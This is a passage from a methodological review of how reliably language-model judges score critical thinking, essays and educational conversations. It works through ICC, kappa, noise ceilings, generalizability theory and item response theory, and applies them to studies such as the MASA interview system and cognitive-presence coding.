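ICC(1) = σ²_conversations ÷ (σ²_conversations + σ²_error)

and for the average of k raters it is

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Psychologists call the second equation the Spearman–Brown formula. If one rater has an ICC of 0.45, the average of two has 0.62. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people rate meaning, used the formula to calculate that an averaged reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it. A paper that reports only the averaged ICC can make poor raters look good. The type of ICC also matters, because absolute agreement counts differences in harshness as error and consistency doesn't, though neither shows which rater is harsher.

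The table gives every statistic for the two invented judges. In the example of the judge that scores too high, the rater spreads 100 conversations evenly over levels 1 to 4 of a five-level scale, and the judge scores each conversation one point higher than the rater does.

| Statistic | Judge that always says "adequate" | Judge that is always one point too high |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 0% |
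| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | −0.11 | 0.67 |
| ICC, one rater, absolute agreement | 0 | 0.72 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 1 |

In the earlier example of a judge that was always one level off, the fault was the same, but weighted kappa was 0.57 because the conversations were less varied and the rater used only three levels. All of these statistics, except exact agreement and Pearson's r in this artificial case, fall when the people scored are more alike, so kappas from a selective university and a mixed high school are hard to compare. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses the common labels from 1977, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", regardless of how alike the people scored are.

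Language-model judges can differ greatly in harshness even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All twelve correlated between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 points below it.

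Reporting two statistics together can show whether harshness explains a disagreement between judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports alpha for the judges' scores and a rank correlation for how they ranked the same answers. If the judges differed only in harshness, alpha would be low and the rank correlation high. The two values were nearly identical, so the judges also disagreed about which answers were better.

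### The noise ceiling

Suppose a judge measures reasoning perfectly, apart from some random noise, and the raters do too. They still won't correlate perfectly, because the noise in one set of scores has nothing to do with the noise in the other. The highest correlation one can expect is

r_max = √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the raters)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this noise ceiling is √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.60 would be close to the highest possible. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be without noise, here about 0.89.

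*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows the use and limits of this correction. The study compared what 25 language models reported about their own habits with how people rated their replies. For wordiness, the correlation was 0.40 and the ceiling was 0.56, so the corrected correlation was 0.71. But the interval around the 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing by 0.56 doesn't reduce that uncertainty. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, and noise in the ratings can't explain this because caution had the most reliable ratings of the five traits.

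The ceiling also applies to the legal study, where the human scores were too noisy to show how good the three judges were. The judges agreed with one another much more than the annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each judge correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own that differs from human judgment. That may be true, but if 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate only about 0.48 with it.

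In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) of their averaged scores was 0.996. With agreement this high, rater noise would explain little of a judge's disagreement with the averaged scores.

### Agreeing with people as well as people agree

Many papers justify using a model as a judge by showing that it agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. Han and colleagues turned this comparison into a "Turing Test for judges", in which 54 models marked 1,994 answers using the same reference answers as three human annotators. A model counted as human-like if its average kappa with the annotators was within one standard deviation of the annotators' average kappa with one another. Twenty-three models met this criterion, and four more scored above that range.

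Parity with humans is a sensible thing to check, but it doesn't prove validity. Some algebra shows why.

Let T be the true quality of the reasoning in a conversation, with a variance of 1. Two raters give the scores

X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are independent noise, each also with a variance of 1. Each rater's scores have a variance of 2, and the two raters share only T, so they correlate 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

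Now let the judge be the earlier program that grades by word count. Its score is L, the length of the student's side of the conversation, rescaled to have a variance of 1, and it adds no noise. Suppose length correlates 0.71 with true quality (more exactly, 1 ÷ √2) and is unrelated to the raters' noise. The covariance of L with X₁ is then 0.71, and the standard deviations are 1 and √2, so

correlation of judge and rater = 0.71 ÷ 1.41 = 0.5

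The word counter agrees with each rater exactly as well as the raters agree with each other, even though it doesn't evaluate the arguments. Its perfect repeatability offsets the agreement it loses by measuring the wrong thing.

Comparing conversations of equal length can distinguish the word counter from a human rater. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two human raters still correlate 0.33 within such a group, while the word counter gives every conversation the same score. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because even with enough of them to average out their noise, the word counter and a new human rater would both correlate 0.71 with the average. Another test is to change the text's length without changing its reasoning. Length is a realistic worry because in Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of wordiness tracked the word count far more closely than people's ratings did.

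A judge can also exceed parity. In the same example, a perfect judge would return T itself and correlate 0.71 with each rater, compared with 0.5 between raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore uses two benchmarks: how well a typical rater agrees with the average of the others, and the higher level that a judge would reach if it always gave the true rating.

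*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) used only human agreement. A judge (GPT-5) scored images, messages and joke acronyms that people had made with a chatbot, and three human raters scored 54 of each. The correlation between pairs of raters' scores averaged 0.298, and the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' was 0.301. The paper calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for a judge.

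A second problem is that 0.298 is the correlation between individual raters, while 0.301 is the correlation between the judge and the average of three raters, which is less noisy. A fourth human rater would also have correlated better with that average than with a single rater. The ceiling formula estimates how much better, if one treats the correlation between pairs of raters as the reliability of a single rater.

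| Task | Two raters | Judge and average of three | Estimate for a fourth rater and average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronym | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

In a fair comparison, the judge did slightly better than a person at comparing images with a target, but less than half as well at the other two tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 54 items, but the judge's overall parity with people came from an uneven comparison and from averaging one good result with two bad ones.

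The same thing happens on a larger scale in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026). Sixteen experts' ratings correlated only 0.158 with one another, while the judge's ratings correlated much more strongly with the experts' average, which the paper treats as evidence in the judge's favour. But a seventeenth expert's ratings would also be expected to correlate more strongly with that average, at about 0.34. The scientific-laws study handled this better because it also compared its judges with each of its five experts individually.

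### Rerunning, rewording and replacing the judge

The simplest way to measure repeatability is to have the same judge score the same work twice. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, using transcripts of 21 German medical students questioning fictional patients. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, each in four configurations. For most configurations, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two runs was 0.76 to 0.87. These scores were averaged over up to four conversations per student, so scores for single conversations would probably be less repeatable. Repeatability was also a poor guide to accuracy. The smaller model's four configurations agreed with one another at 0.60 to 0.81, but with the human raters at less than 0.20.

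Reruns differ mostly because of temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Sunkavalli ran the judges at 0.7, a typical value, and found that temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between reruns, depending on the judge. At a temperature of 0, scores varied much less between reruns, but the judges' harshness changed by no more than nine points out of 1,000. In the medical study, however, a higher temperature raised the small model's average score.

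Taking many readings and averaging them has the same weakness. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges answer each question several times and counted the majority. The errors in repeated answers from the same model correlated between 0.66 and 0.97, so most of the extra votes repeated the first one's mistake. The number of independent votes that K correlated votes are worth is roughly

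K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ were 0.95 for Google's Vantage, its twenty readings of each turn would be worth 1.05 independent ones. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Rewording the prompt tests how much scores depend on its wording, which rerunning the same prompt can't do. A school that adopts a judge picks one wording and keeps it, so any quirk of that wording affects every score. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.89). The order changed more in English (0.56).

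Replacing the model can affect repeatability the most. In Sunkavalli's study, all five upgrades to a newer model shifted the scores by more than chance would explain. Moving from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. If a school had made that switch between two terms, its students' scores would have fallen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing had stayed the same. Upgrading Amazon's Nova Lite raised the average by 125 points. One of the twelve models used as judges became unavailable partway through the study. Sunkavalli recommends keeping a fixed set of essays and rescoring them after every update. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift, 19 points, required about a hundred essays.

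A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models in two families, Qwen3 and MiniMax. The only clear gain was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one up, and no judge was best on all four datasets.

### Splitting up the variance

Generalizability theory puts these sources of error into one analysis. Researchers have several judges score the same texts several times and estimate how much of the variance comes from the texts, the judges, the reruns and their combinations. Sunkavalli's breakdown for the Brazilian essays follows.

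| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Some judges harsher than others | 16.7% |
| Judges ranking essays differently | 14.3% |
| Judges harsher on some topics | 1.0% |
| Reruns of the same judge | 7.8% |

Reruns contribute less variance than any other source except the two small topic effects, yet they are what people usually check. Based on these components, one reading by one judge has a reliability of about 0.60 if the score must hold up when someone else picks the judge. Twenty readings by the same judge raise it only to 0.65, while one reading each by five different judges raises it to 0.88. These figures measure agreement among judges, so they can be high even if all five judges share a bias, such as rewarding length, that carries over into their average.

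The 0.60 is an absolute reliability, which counts harshness as error. The relative reliability, which depends only on whether the essays stay in the same order, is about 0.72. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives both kinds of coefficient for a design that varies the model and the prompt together. A teacher needs the absolute coefficient to apply a pass mark and the relative one to pick out the weakest few students in a class.

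Scores can also vary with the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) includes task as a source of variance, using data from 30 writers, two task types with two tasks each, two human raters and seven AI raters. Task may be the most important source to include for critical thinking. If the skill depends on subject knowledge, as Willingham argues, a student's score could change more with the topic than with the judge, and having more judges read a single chat would not reveal this.

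Item response theory takes another approach. It is a family of models that exam boards use to separate how hard a question is from how able a student is. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one of them to judges:

P(score of at least k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the text, b_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or higher, and a is how sharply the judge distinguishes between texts near that quality. A harsh judge has high values of b_k, and a judge that barely tells texts apart has a low a. A correlation would not separate these two properties from each other or from the quality of the texts.

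Choi and colleagues give the judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with some words swapped for synonyms. Each version gets its own a and b_k, but θ has to be the same for all four. They then check that the variation in θ among texts with the same score differs by less than 10% across the four versions. They also check that marginal reliability, the share of variance in the estimates of θ that isn't uncertainty, exceeds 0.7. Only judges that pass both checks are compared with humans.

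This order of work is useful, but "quality" here means whatever the judge's scores have in common across the four prompts. The word counter would do very well, with θ representing length. The changes to the prompt are also small, and Choi and colleagues regard a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test.

### When a reliability figure describes the texts

Some reliability statistics need neither human scores nor repeated runs. They come from classical test theory, which was developed for exam scores and treats each score as a true value plus error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that these statistics seem to describe the judge but often describe the texts and the checklist.

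Zhu built 210 short science answers by deciding in advance which of ten checklist points each would contain, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers. It produced 180 usable outputs, in which 4.72% of the verdicts were wrong. KR-20, which measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

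A flawless judge would also have got 0.52, so the figure does not measure the judge's reliability. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. Mistakes can even raise KR-20 if the judge makes several on the same answer.

The other two statistics concern pass marks. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with the error in those scores. It can be mistaken for the chance of a correct decision, but it ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 when the judge's pass or fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the mark. Even for the correct verdicts, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail decision would match the result on a much longer checklist. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a checklist, but the estimate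 was only 0.75 to 0.85 for the correct verdicts.

Zhu recommends calculating each statistic on correct verdicts as well, and reporting how often the judge credits a point missing from an answer and how often it overlooks one that is there. Haiku credited missing points 10.4% of the time and overlooked present ones 0.1% of the time, so it was too generous. A few badly worded checklist lines caused much of the problem. When correct verdicts aren't available, Zhu recommends varying the wording of the prompt and measuring how much the scores change. The study used one judge on artificial answers, but its main argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on the judge. The argument also applies to Choi and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, since a judge may fall below it simply because the texts were all about equally good.

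Critical thinking has no correct verdicts of this kind. Zhu could plant a fact about refrigerators in an answer and know it was there, but whether a student has "seriously" weighed an opposing view is a matter of judgment. Researchers therefore have to rely on human raters, whose ratings are noisy.

### Why averages correlate better

In Contreras's study, agreement between people and judges depended on whether their ratings were compared by reply or by model. People and a panel of three judges rated the same 300 replies from the 25 models on five traits. Reply by reply, the human and judge ratings had correlations from 0.14 (for deference) to 0.60 (for caution). When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and correlated the 25 averages, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.78 because averaging removed much of the noise.

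Averaging scores over several replies can raise the correlation between graders. Suppose the real differences between systems have a variance of 1, and each grader's score for a single reply has an additional variance of 4 that the other grader doesn't share. For single replies, the two graders' scores correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If each grader averages twelve replies per system, the unshared variance falls to 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, and the correlation rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33) = 0.75.

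Both figures are correct, but a developer comparing versions of an AI tutor over hundreds of conversations can use the higher one, while a teacher grading one student on one conversation needs the lower one. Papers that report only system averages don't include the lower figure. The higher figure also tends to come from few data points. Contreras's correlations, for example, were based on 25 models, and the intervals around them extended roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in either direction.

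Averaging reduces only the errors that vary from one reply to the next. If a judge favours long replies and one tutor always writes long ones, the tutor keeps that advantage however many conversations are averaged. If the raters also favour long replies, averaging will increase their agreement with the judge, but part of that agreement will come from their shared preference for length.

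## Agreement with human raters on conversations

*Beyond Self-Report* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether a language-model judge matches human raters on critical thinking in conversation. In the study, a system called MASA (Multi-Agent Scenario-based Assessment) interviewed 70 Chinese-speaking participants from a research university, and three experts then scored the transcripts. MASA's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.882, compared with 0.720 for a standard questionnaire that the participants had filled in beforehand.

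### The MASA interview

MASA uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in four roles: setting up an everyday scenario, asking questions about it, checking whether the answers give enough evidence, and scoring the answers. It scores the seven dispositions in the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory, a 70-item questionnaire that Peter and Noreen Facione published in 1992: truth-seeking, open-mindedness, analyticity, systematicity, confidence in one's own reasoning, inquisitiveness and cognitive maturity. Each score ranges from 10 to 60, so the total ranges from 70 to 420. An interview has three to five rounds of questions on each disposition, takes 15 to 25 minutes and costs about $0.41.

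In one interview, MASA asked how the participant would evaluate an online claim that drinking more water makes people more intelligent. The participant said the claim was wrong, because intelligence is largely innate and no scientific evidence connects it to water, and listed searching online, asking medical professionals and reading the literature as ways to check. In the next two rounds, the participant described once looking into the cause of sweaty palms and said that good evidence would usually change their mind. MASA gave the participant 50 out of 60 for truth-seeking.

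A rater looking for skill might have been less impressed, because the participant announced that no evidence existed before describing how to look for it, and gave no grounds for calling intelligence innate. A stated intention to check counts towards the score. Li and colleagues contrast MASA with questionnaires because it captures behaviour, but the participant didn't check anything during this interview. The interview is closer to a long, detailed self-report, although the answers contain some reasoning that a tick on a questionnaire would not.

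MASA also gives generous credit for prompted ideas. In another interview, the scenario was an article claiming that a new data technique is 50% more efficient, and the participant said it sounded great. When MASA asked what they would do first, before recommending it to their team, they said they would pause, look up the source and search for independent tests. They got 52 for truth-seeking, although the question had already implied that they should do something before recommending the technique. Maya's tutor gave a similar hint when it asked whether anything else had changed at the school.

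MASA has no no-evidence label either. After five rounds it has to score the disposition, whatever the participant has said.

### How the experts could agree and disagree

The three experts had backgrounds in educational psychology and critical thinking assessment. They scored the transcripts independently, using the questionnaire's definitions of the seven dispositions. Their Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.443, while the intraclass correlation of their averaged scores was 0.975.

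Both figures can be right because Fleiss kappa counts only exact matches. Suppose two experts score 20 people on a ten-level scale, and the first expert puts two people at each level. The second expert gives one person in each pair the same score and moves the other by one level, swapping people between levels 1 and 2, between levels 3 and 4, and so on. The experts now match on 50% of people, against 10% expected by chance, so

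κ = (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.44

But they are never more than one level apart on a scale of ten, and their scores have a correlation of 0.97.

Averaging the three experts' ratings explains little of the gap between MASA's two figures. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an ICC of 0.975 for three experts corresponds to about 0.93 for one expert, close to the average correlation of 0.933 between pairs of experts. So the experts ranked the participants in nearly the same order but often gave them different exact scores. Their ratings are a good standard for ranking people but a weaker one for deciding who reaches a certain level.

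The correlation of 0.933 between MASA's experts is very high for this kind of judgment. The raters for Google's Vantage agreed only moderately. MASA's experts had an easier job in some ways, since every participant answered questions about the same seven dispositions. If the 0.933 is for total scores, adding up the seven scores would also have cancelled out some of the experts' disagreements about each disposition.

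### How close MASA came to the experts

MASA's scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.90 with those of individual experts, while the experts correlated at 0.933 with one another. MASA's correlation with the experts' average was 0.882, and by the ceiling formula a fourth expert would be expected to reach about 0.95. With 70 participants, the 95% interval around 0.882 runs from about 0.82 to 0.93, so MASA probably falls short of a fourth expert. Li and colleagues call its quality "expert-level", which seems too strong, but the result is still good for an interview that costs 41 cents.

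MASA did less well on statistics that also count differences in level. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the experts' average was 0.740 and its ICC was 0.751. MASA must therefore have scored higher or lower than the experts overall, or spread its scores differently. The scoring prompt may contribute, because it gives the model population means of 43 for most of the dispositions, 47 for analyticity and 45 for confidence. These means are a sensible starting point, but they could pull scores toward the wrong level in a group whose real average was far from them.

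The interviewer also adapts to how much people write. If an answer is shorter than 20 characters, MASA encourages the person and offers examples. If it is longer than 100 characters, MASA asks for specific cases and reasons, so people who write more get more chances to show good thinking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MASA might underrate people who think well but express themselves poorly or don't like typing. Comparing MASA with the experts can't reveal this problem, because the experts read the same transcripts and may have been swayed by the same fluent answers. The word counter in the earlier example agreed with its raters for a similar reason.

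### The comparison with the questionnaire

Li and colleagues conclude from the two correlations, 0.882 and 0.720, that MASA captures critical thinking better than the questionnaire. But MASA and the experts scored the same transcripts, while the questionnaire scores were not based on them. If a participant was tired that day or knew a lot about the scenario, this affected both MASA's and the experts' scores. Some of their agreement therefore comes from the transcript rather than the participant's lasting disposition.

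MASA and the questionnaire also correlated with each other at 0.783. The table gives two invented cases that both fit all three published correlations.

| | Questionnaire is best | MASA is best |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire's correlation with the true disposition | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| MASA's correlation with the true disposition | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Experts' correlation with the true disposition | 0.80 | 0.90 |
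| Part of the 0.882 that comes from sharing a transcript | 0.19 | 0 |

If two measures share only the true disposition, their correlation is the product of their correlations with it. In the left-hand column, that gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 for the questionnaire and the experts, and 0.87 × 0.80 = 0.70 for MASA and the experts, so the remaining 0.19 of the correlation between MASA and the experts must come from the shared transcript. We can't tell from the published figures which column is closer to the truth. A fairer test would compare both measures with expert ratings based on a different conversation or on the participants' coursework.

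Even in the right-hand column, MASA would be a good measure of dispositions, since the questionnaire, the experts and MASA all scored them. But a person can be eager to check claims and still be bad at it, so the 0.882 doesn't show that MASA measures the ability to find flaws in an argument.

Li and colleagues also ran MASA on 1,161 simulated people, where its scores correlated at 0.903 with the simulated people's questionnaire results. GPT-4 wrote these personas, including a description of how critically each one thinks, and models from the same family interviewed and scored them. Li and colleagues concede that this may test the model's consistency with itself. This limitation matters because the evidence that four roles work better than a single model (a weighted kappa of 0.768 against 0.633) comes entirely from the simulated people. Individual scores also differed from the questionnaire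 results more than the high correlation suggests. In 95% of cases, MASA's total was between 31 points below the questionnaire's and 45 points above it, and 45 points is an average of more than six per disposition.

### Debates and classroom discussions

Researchers who tested a debate chatbot in 2025 reported an ICC of 0.78 with human scores, with 97.37% of scores within one point. That percentage requires at least 38 scores (37 of 38). As with the annotators of legal reasoning, agreement within one point is weak evidence unless the scores are well spread out.

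Other researchers scored 112 discussions of texts in fourth- and fifth-grade English lessons in a Texas school district. Their rubric rates the discussion as a whole, from 1 to 4, and they tested judges on four parts of it:

- the teacher connects students' ideas
- the teacher presses students for evidence or reasons
- students build on one another's ideas
- students support their claims with evidence or explanations

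Trained human raters agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 on the 32 lessons that two of them scored. The language-model judges were Mistral and Vicuna, small open models with about seven billion parameters each.

Agreement with human raters depended more on the prompting method than on the choice of model. When a model was given the full transcript and asked for a score, its weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.42 to 0.50. Kappa was 0.49 to 0.65 when the model answered a yes-or-no question about each turn, such as whether the student gave evidence, and the score was calculated from the number of yeses. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised kappa to between 0.60 and 0.77, with the highest value for students supporting their claims. Scoring turn by turn took almost four minutes per transcript, compared with about eleven seconds for asking for a score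 directly.

The lessons came from a randomised trial of coaching for teachers, so the researchers could also check whether the models' scores led to the same conclusion as the human ones. According to the human scores, coaching improved both the students' use of evidence and the overall quality of discussion. Scores from BERT, an older kind of language model that the researchers had trained on human codes, also showed both effects. The four best combinations of model and method agreed with the human raters about as well as BERT or better, but only one of them showed both effects.

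Vicuna's turn-by-turn scores agreed with human scores better than BERT's did on all four parts of the rubric, but the estimated effect of coaching on overall quality was 0.13 with Vicuna's scores, compared with 1.29 with human scores and 1.21 with BERT's. A school that used Vicuna's scores would have concluded that the coaching hardly improved discussions overall. Kappa reflects errors across all lessons, but an estimate of improvement also depends on which lessons the errors are in. If a model misses good moments mainly in the lessons that improved most, the estimated effect can shrink a lot while kappa barely changes. Only eight teachers received the coaching, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

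### Thinking aloud in Colombia and Switzerland

Agreement between raters can also depend on how they receive the evidence. In *Using Multivariate G-Theory to Examine Rater and Source Effects*, 17 trainee teachers, ten in Colombia and seven in Switzerland, read documents of varying trustworthiness about migration and wrote a policy recommendation while thinking aloud. One human rater scored them from video and another from transcripts, on six aspects of critical thinking such as judging trustworthiness and considering other perspectives. The researchers also trained DistilBERT, a small model, on 1,101 segments of text to serve as the AI rater.

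Scores from the AI and the human who used transcripts had an absolute reliability of 0.84 in Colombia and 0.90 in Switzerland. Reliability was lower for the AI and the human who watched the video, at 0.23 in Colombia and 0.59 in Switzerland. The raters using transcripts found more evidence of critical thinking on every aspect, perhaps because they could reread sentences that a viewer heard only once.

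The study concludes that using the same source matters more than whether a rater is human. This is plausible and supports the concern that MASA's agreement with its experts comes partly from the shared transcripts. But a different person did each of the two human jobs, so the gap could also come from one rater being stricter. Seven or ten students are very few for such estimates, and some correlations between aspects had impossible values. The task also wasn't a conversation, because nobody questioned the students or replied to them.

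### Cognitive presence in online forums

Researchers have also tested models on cognitive presence, Garrison and colleagues' scheme for sorting forum messages into phases of inquiry. The results range from near chance to good.

| Study | Model | Texts compared | Agreement with human codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* (2026) | GPT-5.2 | 562 forum records | κ = 0.80 |
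| Lee, Gallard and colleagues (2025), any cognitive presence | Llama 3.1 | 98 threads | 92% exact |
| Lee and colleagues, which phases | Llama 3.3 | 129 phase labels | F1 = 0.66 |
| Wusylko, Olesova and colleagues (2025), graduates | GPT-4 | 273 posts | κ = 0.55 |
| Wusylko and colleagues, undergraduates | GPT-4 | 216 posts | κ = 0.12 |

The most recent model, GPT-5.2, has the best result. *Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* reports that two people coded comments from a large open online course with a kappa of 0.898 and settled their differences with a third expert. GPT-5.2 reached a kappa of 0.803 against the settled codes. The gap between these figures understates how much worse the model did than the people, because the settled codes are an easier target than another coder's first attempt. If the third expert sided with one coder or the other in every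 disagreement, each coder's kappa with the settled codes would be about 0.95, and GPT-5.2's disagreements beyond chance would be roughly four times as common as theirs. The 0.803 also covers codes for social presence (signs of personal connection and community), which may be easier to recognise than phases of inquiry.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect and Summarize Cognitive Presence*, Lee and colleagues used open models from Meta's Llama family on forums from two computing courses at one American university. A model first summarised each thread, and a judge model then decided whether the thread showed any cognitive presence. The judge matched the human label 92% of the time. Always answering "none" would have matched 70% of the time, because 69 of the 98 test threads showed no cognitive presence. Corrected for chance, the judge's agreement with the human labels was a kappa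 of about 0.80.

The judge was much worse at naming the phases. Its overall F1, which combines the share of human labels it found with the share of its own labels that were right, was 0.66. It found 93% of the triggering events, but more than half of the threads it labelled as having a triggering event did not have one. It did worst on resolution, with an F1 of 0.53. Resolution is where a group tests or defends its answer, so it probably matters most to anyone using the scheme to find critical thinking.

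One of Lee and colleagues' examples supports Breivik's objection that the scheme barely measures whether claims are sound. A student's program failed an automatic check because an error message began with a capital letter. Another student spotted the capital, and the first student fixed it. The judge labelled the thread with all four phases and wrote that it promoted deeper understanding. A human coder could reasonably agree, since the thread contained a problem, a suggestion and a fix, but a label that is correct under the scheme would still be weak evidence that anyone had thought critically.

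Wusylko and colleagues, in *Exploration and Potential of AI Generated Feedback for Promoting Cognitive Presence*, used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Copilot to classify posts from two instructional design courses. Adding examples to the prompt raised the kappa for graduates' posts from 0.35 to 0.55, but the kappa for undergraduates' posts stayed at 0.12. Undergraduates' posts may be harder to classify, or most of them may belong to one phase, which would lower kappa even if the model made no more mistakes. Agreement between the two human coders also varied, from 20% to 100% over eight rounds of coding, and they settled their differences before their codes were compared with the model's.

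*Guiding Online Students' Cognitive Presence in Asynchronous Online Discussion*, a 2026 conference abstract, also tests GPT-4. It reports a kappa of 0.79 between human and GPT-4 coding and a kappa of 0.33 for the more accurate prompt, which are hard to reconcile. The 0.33 is closer to what Wusylko and colleagues found.

### Scoring a Socratic tutor

A judge can also score the tutor's side of a conversation. In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis wanted to check whether an AI tutor teaches Socratically, by asking questions that lead students to work things out. They had GPT-4o write both sides of six short dialogues about moving a school's paper registers to a computer system. The tutor was Socratic in three dialogues and not in the other three, and they prompted GPT-4o to make the tutor fail on some criteria. Twelve people and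 a judge, Google's LearnLM, then answered the same six questions about each dialogue.

| Question about the tutor | Typical kappa between judge and raters |
|---|---|
| Is the tone encouraging? | 0.97 |
| Is the next step clear? | 0.83 |
| Does the tutor help without giving the answer? | 0.62 |
| Does the conversation flow naturally? | 0.39 |
| Does the tutor show that it noticed a mistake? | 0.28 |
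| Does the tutor correctly recognise a mistake? | 0.20 |

The judge's ratings matched those of people more closely on tone than on mistakes. This is a problem for measuring critical thinking, because a tutor who warmly accepts a bad argument would do well on the criteria where the judge and people agree. However, with six dialogues, each rater's kappa depends on only six answers per question. If the judge and a rater each answer yes for about half the dialogues, a single different answer lowers their kappa from 1 to about 0.67. Five of the twelve raters were also unfamiliar with the Socratic method, so some of the disagreement about mistakes may have come from the raters' errors. Pauzi and colleagues call the work a pilot, and its ranking of criteria from easy to hard is more useful than the exact numbers.

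### Checklists and impressions in clinical interviews

*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of criteria more directly. French medical students take exams in which they interview someone playing a patient while an evaluator fills in a checklist. The dataset contains recordings of 240 practice interviews with 99 students. Students also played the patients and the evaluators because there were too few outside volunteers. GPT-4o mini served as the judge, using automatic transcripts to mark each checklist item, such as whether the student asked about allergies, as met or not met.

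On 67 of these interviews, the judge's checklist scores had an ICC of 0.41 with the human scores. When Bonzi and colleagues left out exercises that involved analysing a document or talking to someone other than the patient, the ICC rose to 0.85. The documents could be X-rays or test results, and a judge that reads only the conversation may not be able to tell whether the student interpreted them correctly. Bonzi and colleagues call these results preliminary. If missing documents explain the lower agreement, the same problem would affect judges of critical thinking whenever students discuss an article or a chart that isn't in the judge's prompt.

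Bonzi and colleagues also asked six people to rate how natural, fluent and coherent twelve dialogues were, with two people rating each dialogue.

| Criterion | ICC between people | Correlation of judge and people's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Fluency | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| Coherence | −0.04 | 0.76 |

With ICCs near zero, the noise ceiling would also be near zero, so a judge shouldn't be able to reach a correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating. With only twelve dialogues, the most likely explanations are luck, an underestimated ICC, or a few unusual dialogues. The rank correlation for coherence, which extreme scores affect less, was only 0.45. These ratings can't show whether the judge recognised coherence well or badly.

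Agreement is lower on impressions like these than on checklist items because raters have to decide for themselves what counts as coherent, while "asked about allergies" leaves little to decide. But a checklist item may not show whether a student understands what she is doing, since she can ask about allergies without knowing why the answer matters. Critical thinking rubrics usually fall somewhere between the two. Raters can check whether a student mentioned another explanation almost as they would a checklist item, but they have to rely more on impression to judge whether she weighed it seriously.

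### Where the results agree and conflict

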